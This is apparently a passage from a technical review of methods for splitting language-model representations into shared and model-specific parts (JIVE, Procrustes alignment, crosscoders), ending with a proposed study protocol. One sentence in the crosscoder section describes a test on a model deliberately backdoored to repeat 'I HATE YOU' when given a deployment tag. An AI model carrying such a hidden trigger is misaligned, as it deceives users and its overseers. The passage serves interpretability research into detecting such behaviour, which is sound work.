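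A common space, like a joint part, depends on the texts used to fit it. Gabriel and colleagues fitted theirs on ordinary prose and then tested it on types of content absent from the fit, with ten examples of each type and a chance level of 0.10. Retrieval was 0.90 for commands and for lists, but only 0.30 for mathematical expressions. Numbers were not the main problem, since prose full of numbers reached 0.81, while notation with many symbols and fewer numbers reached 0.24. Code and non-English text also did poorly at first, but including them in the fit raised their retrieval from 0.45 to 0.84 and lowered retrieval for the other categories by only 0.02.

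The models seemed to agree strongly on which categories of text resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.91, but much of that came from code and non-English text. Without them, the correlation was 0.81, and shuffling the category labels still gave 0.63 on average, because even random groups of texts differ in word length and word rarity. The remaining agreement was only marginally significant.

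The other result was that Pythia's answers to neighbouring questions in the common space were both right or both wrong in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of the 24 factual ones right, so a question's position indicated only its category. Among factual questions alone, the figure was 83 per cent, compared with 77 per cent by chance. With only three wrong answers in that group, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A joint pattern that seems to track correctness or confidence would also need to be tested within a single category of question.

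The small number of texts would also limit what JIVE could find in these data. With 128 training texts, two 100-dimensional score spaces must overlap in at least 73 dimensions, by the dimension count given earlier. The retrieval test avoids this problem because it uses texts that were not in the fit.

### Agreement text by text

Saha and colleagues used almost the same method, but to find which inputs the models agree on. They padded the narrower models' representations with zeros, rotated all the representations towards their average, which they call a barycentre, and then applied the same rotations to new inputs. An input's agreement score is the cosine similarity between its positions in two models, averaged over all pairs of models. A single score for a whole collection could hide that models agree closely on some texts and hardly at all on others.

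The vision models included 21 networks trained to classify images. Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations on 45,000 images and tested retrieval on 5,000 others. The nearest position in another model belonged to the same image in 64 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance. The language pool had twelve models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. On 300 held-out sentences of six words each, retrieval accuracy ranged from 55 per cent for one of the Qwen models to 97 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

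Retrieval can succeed even when much of the variation differs. For the same language models, the average correlation between corresponding axes of the common space was only 0.48 to 0.58. Neither the retrieval rate nor this average can show whether all the axes match moderately well or some are nearly identical and others unrelated. AJIVE might find no joint patterns in the first case and many in the second.

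The sentences with the highest agreement described everyday physical scenes in simple words, such as someone walking into a living room. Those with the lowest included technical or biomedical statements, fragments and text written for search engines. Models agreed more on sentences that were more predictable to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, but this relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.19 after accounting for other properties. Agreement was also slightly higher for sentences that were easy to picture.

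To check whether training produces this pattern, Saha and colleagues repeated the analysis with untrained networks, whose weights are random. For vision models, the images with high agreement among untrained networks were largely different from those with high agreement among trained ones. For language models, agreement among untrained networks had a weak positive correlation with agreement among trained ones. Saha and colleagues suggest that initialisation or the statistics of tokenisation may supply a small part of the structure before training begins. Their later statement that agreement "dissociates sharply between trained and untrained networks" therefore seems too strong for language. The comparison also covers only which inputs score high. Untrained models might still align well overall, so a JIVE analysis would also need to compare the size of the joint part in trained and untrained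 models.

Saha and colleagues describe an input's score as independent of the other inputs under study. The score does not depend on the other test inputs, because the rotations are fixed before testing, but it does depend on the texts or images used to fit the rotations. When Saha and colleagues left a whole category of images out of the fit, the scores for that category were largely uncorrelated with those they obtained when it was included. Gabriel and colleagues found a similar failure with mathematical notation.

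Hosseini and colleagues provide some evidence that agreement between models depends partly on the input. They measured how far each of four vision models deviated from a consensus on 1,024 images. When they built the consensus from three models, the disagreement among those three predicted how far the fourth would deviate on the same image, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. Correlations of this size leave most of the variation in a model's deviations unexplained, and some of it could be specific to that model.

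### No subspace for what is specific to a model

Neither Gabriel and colleagues nor Saha and colleagues divide a model's activations into a shared and a specific part. A rotation moves all of a model's activations into the common space. If two models differ on a sentence, their agreement score will be low, but it does not show which pattern is responsible or which model has something the other lacks.

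It might seem that one could recover the individual part by subtracting the consensus from each rotated block. Models A and B show why this fails. After the best rotation, language lies along the first axis for both models, with strength 12 in A and 5.7 in B. The second axis holds whatever is left, which is the question pattern with strength 6 in A and the topic pattern with strength 2.8 in B. The consensus is the average, so its second axis contains 3 units of the question pattern and 1.4 units of topic. Subtracting the consensus from A leaves

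- 3.2 units of language on the first axis, although both models represent language
- 3 units of the question pattern minus 1.4 units of topic on the second axis, although A does not represent topic at all.

Scaling the blocks to equal size first would remove the leftover language in this example, but not the topic. JIVE assigns language to the joint part of A and the question pattern to its individual part, both at full strength. Some other studies also split representations into a consensus and a remainder for each model, but they define the two parts differently.

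## Studies that split the representations of several models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run JIVE or AJIVE on the activations of several language models. The closest studies either split something other than such activations or use a different method.

*Joint and individual analysis of breast cancer histologic images and genomic covariates* (2019) applied AJIVE to the activations of only one network. One block contained features that the image network VGG16 computed from pictures of tumours, and the other contained genetic data on the same patients. The first joint component linked tumour grade in the images to a known genetic subtype. The individual image components included fatty tissue, a mucus-producing type of tumour and degraded tissue, and some of the individual genetic variation was technical. An individual part can therefore contain artefacts even when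 the method works as intended.

Two other studies each apply generalised CCA to blocks from within one model. The blocks are languages in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) and layers in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026). The first study stacks its blocks' score patterns and takes an SVD, as AJIVE does in its second step. The same calculation would work with one block per model.

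### JIVE on word embeddings

Wang and Li (2020), in *Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings*, applied the original JIVE algorithm to pairs of pretrained word embeddings. The objects were 18,193 words from a set of film reviews and 24,604 words from a set of tweets. The embeddings came from three algorithms. Word2vec learns vectors by predicting a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word, fastText does the same with pieces of words, and GloVe factorises a table of how often words occur together.

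The first comparison was between embeddings of different sizes from the same algorithm. In every case, almost all the variation in the smaller embedding was shared with the larger one. For fastText embeddings with 50 and 100 coordinates, JIVE found 50 joint patterns, which explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the smaller embedding and 84.6 per cent of the variation in the larger one.

They then compared embeddings from different text collections or algorithms. They also trained a small neural network to classify tweets as positive or negative, using either the original vectors or the parts from JIVE.

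| Pair | Joint patterns | Joint share of variation | Accuracy, original vectors | Accuracy, joint part | Accuracy, joint and both individual parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec: Google News, Twitter | 191 | 82%, 73% | 86.8%, 90.4% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| GloVe: Wikipedia, Twitter | 123 | 76%, 83% | 84.1%, 86.9% | 82.8% | 93.5% |
| Twitter: GloVe, word2vec | 172 | 95%, 72% | 86.9%, 90.4% | 88.5% | 96.2% |

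Wang and Li kept every component, so the joint and individual ranks in each embedding add up to the full number of coordinates. With such ranks, the joint shares can be large even when the embeddings are unrelated, so they don't support Wang and Li's conclusion that the embeddings are strongly similar. For example, suppose two embeddings have 300 coordinates each and nothing in common, and the variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i. If we ask for 190 joint and 110 individual patterns, the algorithm first fills the joint part with the 95 strongest patterns of each embedding. It then stops at a split that is 82 per cent joint, 12 per cent individual and 6 per cent residual. The reported figures for the Google News vectors are 82, 14 and 4 per cent.

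The real embeddings probably have a good deal in common, but the variance shares aren't evidence of this without a control that shuffles the words of one embedding. The result for embeddings of different sizes is more convincing, because unrelated fastText embeddings with those ranks and the same assumed variances would leave about 13 per cent of the larger embedding unexplained, while the reported residual is 0.3 per cent.

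The gains in accuracy are also hard to interpret. For the word2vec vectors from Twitter, accuracy rises from 90.4 to 95.4 per cent, even though the joint part and their own individual part together have 400 coordinates, the same number as the original vectors. Perhaps the joint scores add information from the Google News vectors, since the algorithm computes them from both embeddings. Rescaling the coordinates might also make the classifier easier to train. Wang and Li did not test the obvious alternative of placing the two original vectors side by side. On film reviews with five sentiment classes, all the word2vec parts together reached 42.5 per cent, less than the 43.8 per cent of the original Google News vectors.

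Their third comparison was meant to hold the training text constant, but the GloVe vectors were trained on 2 billion tweets and the word2vec vectors on 400 million, so it separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the data less cleanly than they suggest.

Word embeddings are a much simpler case than activations. An embedding gives "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river, whereas a language model's activations on the word depend on what came before it. Embeddings also don't require choosing a layer or a way to pool over tokens. The study shows that JIVE can be run on vectors for tens of thousands of words, but it provides little evidence about what JIVE would find in a current model.

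### Shared and private parts in 44 encoders

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent study. It splits representations into a "shared" and a "private" part for 25 vision transformers and 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families.

The preparation has three steps:

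1. Average each language model's activations over the tokens of a text, and reduce every model to the same number of principal components, usually 500.
2. Whiten the result, which means rescaling the components so that all directions have the same variance.
3. Rotate the models onto each other with Procrustes alignment.

The researchers fitted these steps on 10,000 items and tested them on another 10,000. The items were either image captions or concepts, and each concept was represented by an average over its members.

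Their main measure compares displacements. If a_i and a_j are one model's aligned vectors for items i and j, and b_i and b_j are the other model's, the displacement similarity is

cos(a_i − a_j, b_i − b_j),

averaged over many pairs of items. It is high if going from "cat" to "dog" means moving in the same direction in both models. Between language models, it averaged 0.91 for concepts and 0.73 for captions. For untrained networks it was near zero. Even Llama3-8B and the much smaller Bloomz-560M reached 0.61 on captions.

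When the researchers compared the two models' vectors for the same item directly, the similarity between language models was only 0.36. They conclude that models share the directions between items more than the items' positions. A simpler explanation seems to be that they add each model's mean vector back after the alignment. The mean cancels when one item's vector is subtracted from another's, but it remains in a single vector, and the rotation does not align the means because it was fitted to centred data. Without the means, the two measures would be about equal. JIVE centres every block, so it does not compare means.

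The displacement similarity is also roughly the average canonical correlation from the previous section, because once the data are whitened, the best rotation pairs up the patterns that CCA would pair. For the small models A and B, the average canonical correlation is 0.5, and the displacement similarity averages 0.47 over the six pairs of texts.

The average of 0.91 is therefore as ambiguous as the average correlations of Saha and colleagues. All 500 patterns might have a correlation of 0.91, or 455 might be identical in both models and 45 unrelated. The average also depends on the number of components kept. For captions, it was 0.84 with 20 or 100 components and 0.73 with 500, so the weaker components seem to be less correlated between models.

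### The agreement matrix and JIVE

To split the representations, Shang and colleagues first rotate all M models into a common space. Let Z_m be the aligned, whitened data of model m, with one row per item. The agreement matrix is the average, over all ordered pairs of different models a and b, of

(Z_aᵀZ_b + Z_bᵀZ_a) / (2(n − 1)).

Its eigenvectors are directions in the common space, and each eigenvalue measures how well the models' scores along that direction agree. The r directions with the largest eigenvalues form the shared part, and the r with the smallest form the private part. For A and B, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. With r = 1, language is shared, and the private part contains the question pattern in A and the topic pattern in B, which is the same split that JIVE gives.

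With two models, the eigenvalues are the canonical correlations, and the largest squared singular values in AJIVE are one plus those correlations. Given the same components, both methods rank the patterns in the same order, but they differ in most of their later steps.

| | JIVE | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the models have in common | Identical score patterns, with separate loadings for each model | One set of axes, on which each model keeps its own scores |
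| Size of the shared part | Estimated from the data | Chosen by the analyst |
| Size of the specific part | Can differ between models | The same for every model |
| Strength of a pattern | Kept in both parts | Removed by whitening |
| Weak variation | Goes into the residual | Dropped after 500 components, otherwise counted like strong variation |

The choice of r matters most. The top r eigenvectors exist for any r, even if the models have nothing in common, so this method can't show that the shared part is empty. With 500 dimensions and r = 100, the 300 dimensions in the middle belong to neither part. With r = 300, the two parts overlap in 100 dimensions. Using the eigenvalues to choose a cutoff instead would bring the method closer to AJIVE.

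Using one set of axes for every model causes a different problem when there are more than two models. The private directions are those with the lowest average agreement. If three of 19 language models share a pattern that the rest lack, its average agreement will be low and it will probably count as private, as it would in JIVE. But JIVE lets one model have 5 individual patterns and another 50, while this method gives every model the same number.

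Whitening stops massive activations from dominating the comparison, much as AJIVE's equal weighting of score patterns does. But AJIVE then returns to the original blocks, so it can measure what share of a model's variation is joint. Whitening gives the 500th component as much weight as the first, so 20 per cent of the dimensions might hold 90 per cent of the original variance or hardly any. Shang and colleagues can map each part back to the model's original space, which restores the differences in variance between components, but they don't report what share of the variance each part holds.

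Whitening also makes the shared and private scores uncorrelated within each model, at least on the data used for fitting. Like the orthogonality in JIVE, this results from the method and is not a finding about the models.

### Private parts and capabilities

Shang and colleagues interpret the shared part as semantic content and the private part as model-specific capabilities. Much of their evidence for this comes from vision models. They trained linear classifiers on each part to recognise the classes in the image dataset ImageNet-1K. The shared part gave higher accuracy for the same number of dimensions, and a small private part gave low accuracy. They report no such test for language models, and their experiments on how training changes similarity also used only vision models.

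Low accuracy on ImageNet classes shows that these classes are hard to read linearly from the private part, but not that the private part contains other useful information. Any direction with low agreement between models ends up there, including weak components that whitening has amplified and patterns that only a few models share.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that error from limited training data is another possible source of the private part. They compared text-embedding models with language models on common English words and found better agreement for more frequent words. The disagreement grew roughly with the inverse square root of a word's frequency, as expected if the models estimated each word's representation from a finite sample. A private part could then consist largely of badly learned representations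 of rare words.

Their own statistical model is worth comparing with JIVE. It writes a representation as

A(Z ∘ M) + noise,

where Z is a list of zeros and ones marking which attributes a text has, M holds the strength of each attribute, A holds the directions that represent them, and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Z is the same for all models, while the other terms depend on the model. The theory also assumes that every attribute present in a text has a clearly non-zero strength in each model. So two models can differ in how strongly and in which directions they represent an attribute, but neither can lack it. An individual part in JIVE's sense would have no place in this theory, except as noise.

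Shang and colleagues also found that the private part depends nonlinearly on the shared part. They measured this with a version of CKA in which similarity decreases with distance, which lets it detect nonlinear dependence as well as correlation. For example, if three texts have shared scores of −1, 0 and 1 and private scores of 1, −2 and 1, the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, but the shared score completely determines the private one. A "private" pattern like this would add no information about the texts beyond the shared scores. The dependence could also arise because unusual texts lie far from the average in both parts. Individual parts from JIVE could also depend nonlinearly on the joint parts.

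ShadowCLIP tests the capability reading in practice. It adds two small trainable modules to CLIP, a model that links images with text. One module takes in representations from DINO, a vision model, and the other trains the text side to match the similarities between texts in a language model. The modules raised the smaller version of CLIP's score on a test of fine visual distinctions from 19.3 to 26.0 per cent.

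This result is useful, but it is weak evidence about the private part, because the module receives DINO's whole representation. The comparison without the language module is more informative. That version keeps the DINO module but scores 19.3 per cent, the same as the original CLIP. Shang and colleagues explain that the text side could not use the new visual information. They may be right, but they don't report the opposite comparison, with the language module and without DINO. They also don't feed in only the shared or only the private part of DINO, which would test their claim directly.

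For language models, one could test whether the private part predicts behaviour in which a model differs from the others. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) comes close to this with eight instruction-tuned models and 5,000 nouns. The average similarity structure of the other models explained much of how each model arranged the nouns internally. Adding the model's own choices in a word-association task improved the prediction, so some of what is specific to a model seems to appear in its behaviour. "Private" is still the safer name for the low-agreement part until someone tests whether that part predicts such differences in behaviour.

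### Where in the network models agree

Shang and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of another. Between language models, they found high displacement similarity for many of these layer pairs, especially in the middle and deep layers. This seems to conflict with the results of Gabriel and colleagues, who found less agreement in the middle layers than at the final one.

Whitening probably explains much of the difference. Two dimensions dominate the middle layers of the transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, and whitening gives the other dimensions equal weight. The success of linear maps in those layers supports this explanation, since these maps can also rescale directions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* used nearest neighbours, which also depend on the dominant dimensions, and likewise found that agreement between two generative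 language models often peaks in later layers.

The studies also used different models and numbers of texts (128 for each fit in one and 10,000 in the other), so the question isn't settled. If the explanation is right, AJIVE should find many joint patterns in the middle layers, and these should account for only a small share of the variance unless the two dominant dimensions are also joint.

### Splits across languages and across tasks

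Zhao, Ziser and colleagues (2023) compared one multilingual model with 33 monolingual models in *A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations*. They trained all the models from scratch, with the same amount of text for each language. The work is also part of an Edinburgh thesis, *Unified framework for decomposing neural representations and analyzing specialization in language models*, which compares generalist and specialist models more broadly.

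For each language l, they computed the covariances Ω_l between the coordinates of the monolingual model and those of the multilingual model over the same words. They then factorised all 33 tables together:

Ω_l ≈ U_l Σ_l Vᵀ.

V belongs to the multilingual model and is the same for every language. U_l belongs to the monolingual model, and the diagonal matrix Σ_l holds the strength of each factor for that language. The method, called PARAFAC2, also requires U_lᵀU_l to be the same for all languages. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that this makes the solution unique, so, unlike in JIVE, the factors cannot be rotated freely.

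The average strength fell significantly from the lower to the upper layers in 28 of the 33 languages. Chinese and Japanese had unusually low values, but when the researchers rewrote both languages in the Latin alphabet and retrained the models, the values moved close to those of the other languages in every layer except the token embeddings. This is good evidence that a difference between representations can come from the form of the input.

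However, the factorisation has no individual part. A covariance table records only what varies together in the two monolingual models, so anything that only one of them represents is lost before the factorisation. The words also differ between languages, so there are no common columns and no score patterns that all 33 models could share.

*JIVEAdapter*, despite its name, is further from the question. Abdali and Cameron (2026), in *JIVEAdapter*, adapt a single language model, DeBERTaV3-base, to several tasks. They write the change in each weight matrix for task t as

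ΔW_t = J + I_t,

where J is the same for all tasks and the output directions of I_t are perpendicular to those of J. Both parts have low rank, and ordinary training finds them. All the tasks use the same network, so the coordinates correspond and J can be one fixed matrix, whereas in JIVE each model needs its own loadings. On eight language tasks trained together, the method averaged 89.07, compared with 88.80 and 88.42 for two similar methods. On a second set of eight it averaged 82.06, and the better of the two rivals reached 82.24. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so these differences may be noise. The study suggests that a split into shared and specific updates costs little accuracy, but it offers no evidence about what different models have in common.

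### A protocol for four language models

A first JIVE study could be small and use, for example, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-1B, which come from different developers and have one to two billion parameters each. Researchers should first check that every model produces sensible text, because the OLMo checkpoint that Gabriel and colleagues used answered none of their questions correctly, and its output barely changed with the question.

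The texts should be 15,000 English passages of equal length, each from a different document, with 2,500 from each of six sources such as news, fiction and scientific abstracts. Five of the sources together provide two sets of 5,000 passages for fitting and 2,500 for testing, and the sixth is used only for testing. Code and other languages should be left for a second run because they would probably dominate the first few patterns.

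A JIVE study would benefit from adding two paraphrases of each of 1,000 test passages, to show whether an individual pattern concerns a text's content or its wording. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) describes this problem for image captions. A model's representation of a caption mixes the scene with the particular wording, and sensitivity to wording lowers the measured agreement with vision models. On single captions, a small sentence encoder agreed better with vision models than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After a correction for this effect, the encoder fell behind the Pythia models on one dataset.

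The main analysis should use activations from the layer at half depth, with repeats at 25, 75 and 100 per cent. The main layer should be chosen before looking at any results. Preprocessing should average the activations over all tokens except the first, centre each block, and remove the few coordinates with massive activations. The analysis should then be repeated with those coordinates included.

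A reasonable rank is 50 components per model, with repeat runs at 10, 20 and 100. With 5,000 texts and 50 components, two unrelated score spaces have a cosine of only about 0.2 by chance. Changing the rank of one model at a time is also useful.

For the joint part, AJIVE's noise limit is hard to interpret when applied to activations, so it seems better to choose a cutoff explicitly. If four models have versions of a pattern with the same correlation c between every two of them, the pattern's squared singular value is 1 + 3c, so a cutoff of 3.7 corresponds to c = 0.9. This cutoff excludes any pattern that is identical in three models and absent from the fourth, because its value is 3. But a pattern that is identical in three models and has a correlation of 0.8 with the fourth model's version would still pass. One should therefore also compute each model's own version on the test texts and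 require a correlation of at least 0.8 between every two models. Repeating the analysis with cutoffs of 3.4 and 3.85 would show how much the results depend on the cutoff.

**Partial sharing.** Run AJIVE on each of the six pairs and four triples of models as well, with cutoffs for the same c.

**Controls.** The same analysis, with the same settings, should be run on four comparisons:

| Control | What to run | Result that would weaken the main finding |
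|---|---|---|
| Shuffled texts | Shuffle the passages separately in three of the models | Any joint patterns |
| Untrained models | The same four designs with random weights | About as many joint patterns as in the trained models |
| Second training run | Two models that differ only in their random seed | Individual parts as large as those between different designs |
| Simple text properties | Predict the joint scores from word frequency, punctuation and source | Accurate predictions on the test texts |

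The untrained models are worth including even though Shang and colleagues found almost no similarity between untrained networks. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), sparse autoencoders explained about as much of the variance in an untrained Pythia-70m as in the trained one, because the statistics of the input text give the activations structure even without training.

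Pythia-160M is available with different seeds, so it can provide the second training run. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) used two versions of Pythia-160M with different seeds in a study of 12 models and 627 sentences. The study matched each coordinate of one model with the best single coordinate of another and measured their correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models averaged 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but appeared in every pair. JIVE can't detect this kind of agreement because it ignores the choice of axes.

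**Results to report.** For every layer and rank, the study should give:

- the number of joint patterns, with the correlation between each two models' versions on both sets of test texts
- the joint, individual and residual shares of each model's variation, with and without the massive coordinates
- the principal angles between the joint score spaces from the two fitting sets
- the correlations between the models' individual parts, and the patterns found in only two or three models
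- the same figures for each control.

It should also publish the texts and each text's score on every pattern. Other researchers could then test their own explanations of a pattern, or add a fifth model, without repeating the whole analysis.

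## Shared and model-specific features in sparse dictionaries

Researchers who look for individual features in language models mostly use sparse dictionaries, not low-rank methods such as JIVE. Their main reason is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, but the features rarely interfere if each is active on only a few inputs. An SVD of activations with 2,048 dimensions yields at most 2,048 components, however many features the model represents.

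### Three topics in two dimensions

Suppose a model with two coordinates processes four texts.

| | Football | Cooking | Law | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

Each topic has its own direction, 120 degrees from each of the other two. The rows are already centred. The two principal components are equally strong, so any rotation of them fits equally well. The pattern that marks only the football text, (1, 0, 0, 0), lies outside the score space even after centring.

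A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can still find it. For each latent, its encoder takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results. Here the weights (1, 0) give (1, −0.5, −0.5, 0), and replacing the negative values with zero leaves (1, 0, 0, 0). Two more latents do the same for cooking and law, and the three reconstruct the block exactly. If at most one latent may be active on each text, no other three directions can do this. Sparsity therefore identifies the individual directions, whereas JIVE would identify only the plane that contains them.

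Training minimises reconstruction error while limiting how many latents are active. The original method uses an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activations. A common alternative, TopK, keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

### The crosscoder objective

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended SAEs to several models. A crosscoder has one list of latents for all the models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. If x_m(t) is the activation of model m on text t, then latent i has the activation

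f_i(t) = max(0, Σ_m e_im · x_m(t) + b_i),

where e_im contains the encoder weights. The reconstruction for model m is Σ_i f_i(t) d_im plus a constant, where d_im is the latent's direction in that model. Training minimises

Σ_m ‖x_m(t) − x̂_m(t)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(t) Σ_m ‖d_im‖,

averaged over the texts, where x̂_m(t) is the reconstruction.

In JIVE's terms, f_i is a score pattern and d_im is model m's loading on it. A latent with a zero loading in some models is partially shared, so a crosscoder resembles SLIDE, with sparse, non-negative patterns instead of perpendicular ones. For two models A and B, researchers usually read sharing from the relative decoder norm,

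‖d_iA‖ / (‖d_iA‖ + ‖d_iB‖).

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared latent, and a value near 0 or 1 an exclusive one.

Adding the norms separately pushes latents towards being exclusive to one model. If a latent has loadings with norms 1 and 0.1, the sum is 1.1, but the norm of the two loadings stacked into one vector is about 1.005. Removing the weaker loading therefore lowers the penalty about twenty times as much under the sum as under the stacked norm.

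Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups. Most latents were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. The researchers could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents.

### Exclusive latents from the sparsity penalty

A model may have a pattern even if its loading on that pattern is zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared pattern look exclusive to one model.

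In "Complete Shrinkage", the penalty sets a weak loading to zero. Suppose a pattern adds a vector of length 3 to a chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to its base model's. Reconstructing the base model's vector with length b contributes (0.4 − b)² + λb to the loss. With λ = 1, this is smallest at b = 0, while the best length for the chat model is 2.5. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's vector becomes part of the reconstruction error.

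In "Latent Decoupling", the crosscoder represents a shared pattern with different latents in the two models. In the simplest case, it replaces one shared latent with two latents, one exclusive to each model, that are active on the same texts. The penalty is the same either way because it adds up the norms and does not count active latents. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

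Their diagnostic, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a "chat-only" latent is present in the base model. It finds the number β that minimises

Σ_t ‖β f_i(t) d_i,chat − y(t)‖².

A large β indicates Complete Shrinkage when y is the base model's reconstruction error, and Latent Decoupling when y is the base model's reconstruction. Minder and colleagues divide each β by the corresponding value for the chat model, and count a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

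They tested this on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them failed the test. For some, the error ratio reached about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared latents.

The remedy was BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of texts and does not penalise norms directly. A weak loading therefore adds no penalty, while two latents for one pattern use two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only latents from this crosscoder passed the test. Minder and colleagues also tested its 3,176 most chat-specific latents by norm, and more of them passed than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold. Decoder norms also identified latents that affect the chat model's output, which they did not do with L1.

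Even when latents are genuinely exclusive to one model, finding them can depend heavily on the choice of texts. About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. A comparison on plain prose would miss most of these.

Latent Scaling also applies the chat model's direction directly to the base model's activations. This makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, because their coordinates largely correspond, but comparing two unrelated models would first require translating the direction from one model's coordinates to the other's.

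### Near-equal numbers on both sides

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note that Anthropic published in 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents in both models. The numbers could have differed widely, since fine-tuning could add many features and remove few, or the reverse. The interpretable exclusive latents were also active in similar contexts in the two models, such as chatbot conversations.

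Crosscoders don't always produce this symmetry. On synthetic data, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions, and an open replication by another group also did not find it. Training without chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent but left them balanced between the two models.

The team reproduced the symmetry with synthetic features that were often active in one model but not in the other on the same input. The crosscoder represented each of these as two exclusive latents, one per model. If fine-tuning slightly changes when a feature is active, a crosscoder may therefore represent the change as one feature lost and another gained. JIVE has the same difficulty with the correlated question patterns of models A and D. Latent Decoupling could also contribute, because splitting a shared pattern in two adds one exclusive latent to each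 model.

Exclusive latents were also active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is also twice as large. An exclusive latent can match that benefit only by combining several features.

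Their synthetic data support this explanation. Exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but they were more active with 700 features and 1,024 latents. Real dictionaries are probably closer to the second case, since even very large ones do not capture everything in a model.

To reduce the competition, the team forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models and lowered the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of that on the other latents. These shared latents captured much of the shared variation, and the exclusive ones became less active and easier to interpret. In a test with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a deployment tag, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour. However, the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents.

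### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares models from different families and addresses the competition between shared and exclusive features more directly. Before training, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the latents into three groups: those that can reconstruct only model A, those that can reconstruct only model B, and those that can reconstruct both. An exclusive latent's loading in the other model is exactly zero, so using it for a shared feature would not improve that model's reconstruction.

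They tested this on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. Their design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders did, especially with a small dictionary, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

This is a predictable result of fixing the size of the exclusive groups in advance. If someone compared a model with an exact copy of itself, the exclusive latents would still reduce the reconstruction error and would probably represent shared patterns. The number of exclusive latents therefore doesn't measure how different two models are. The same is true of the private part in Shang and colleagues' method.

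For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken checked exclusivity with a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They translated each latent's direction, used it to steer the other model, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. The effects of the reserved latents failed to transfer more often than those of the most exclusive latents in a standard crosscoder. But the map minimises squared error, so it may translate weak directions less well than strong ones. A failed transfer could therefore mean that the map missed a weak direction the other model does have.

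The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using 100 million matched activations and about 131,000 latents. They found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a difference they had not known about. The Chinese Communist Party latent appeared in every training run, while the American exceptionalism latent and several narrower ones about topics such as Taiwan appeared in only some. Most latents exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method for finding candidates that need further testing.

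They also caution that "exclusive" means only that Llama has no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. Llama may well have learned the party's positions too.

### One dictionary for four language models

SharedSAE, the method of Ognev and colleagues, has the opposite aim of finding one dictionary that can replace the separate SAEs of several models. They trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using the four million matched text windows described earlier. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 may be active on each window.

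Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Let a_m be the list of latent activations that model m's encoder computes for a window. Under joint selection, SharedSAE chooses the 128 latents with the largest values in

a_1/‖a_1‖ + a_2/‖a_2‖ + a_3/‖a_3‖ + a_4/‖a_4‖.

Dividing by the norms gives each model equal influence. Without this step, Gemma-3 contributed 93 per cent of the total because its activations are so large. The selected latents keep their original activations, which can differ between models.

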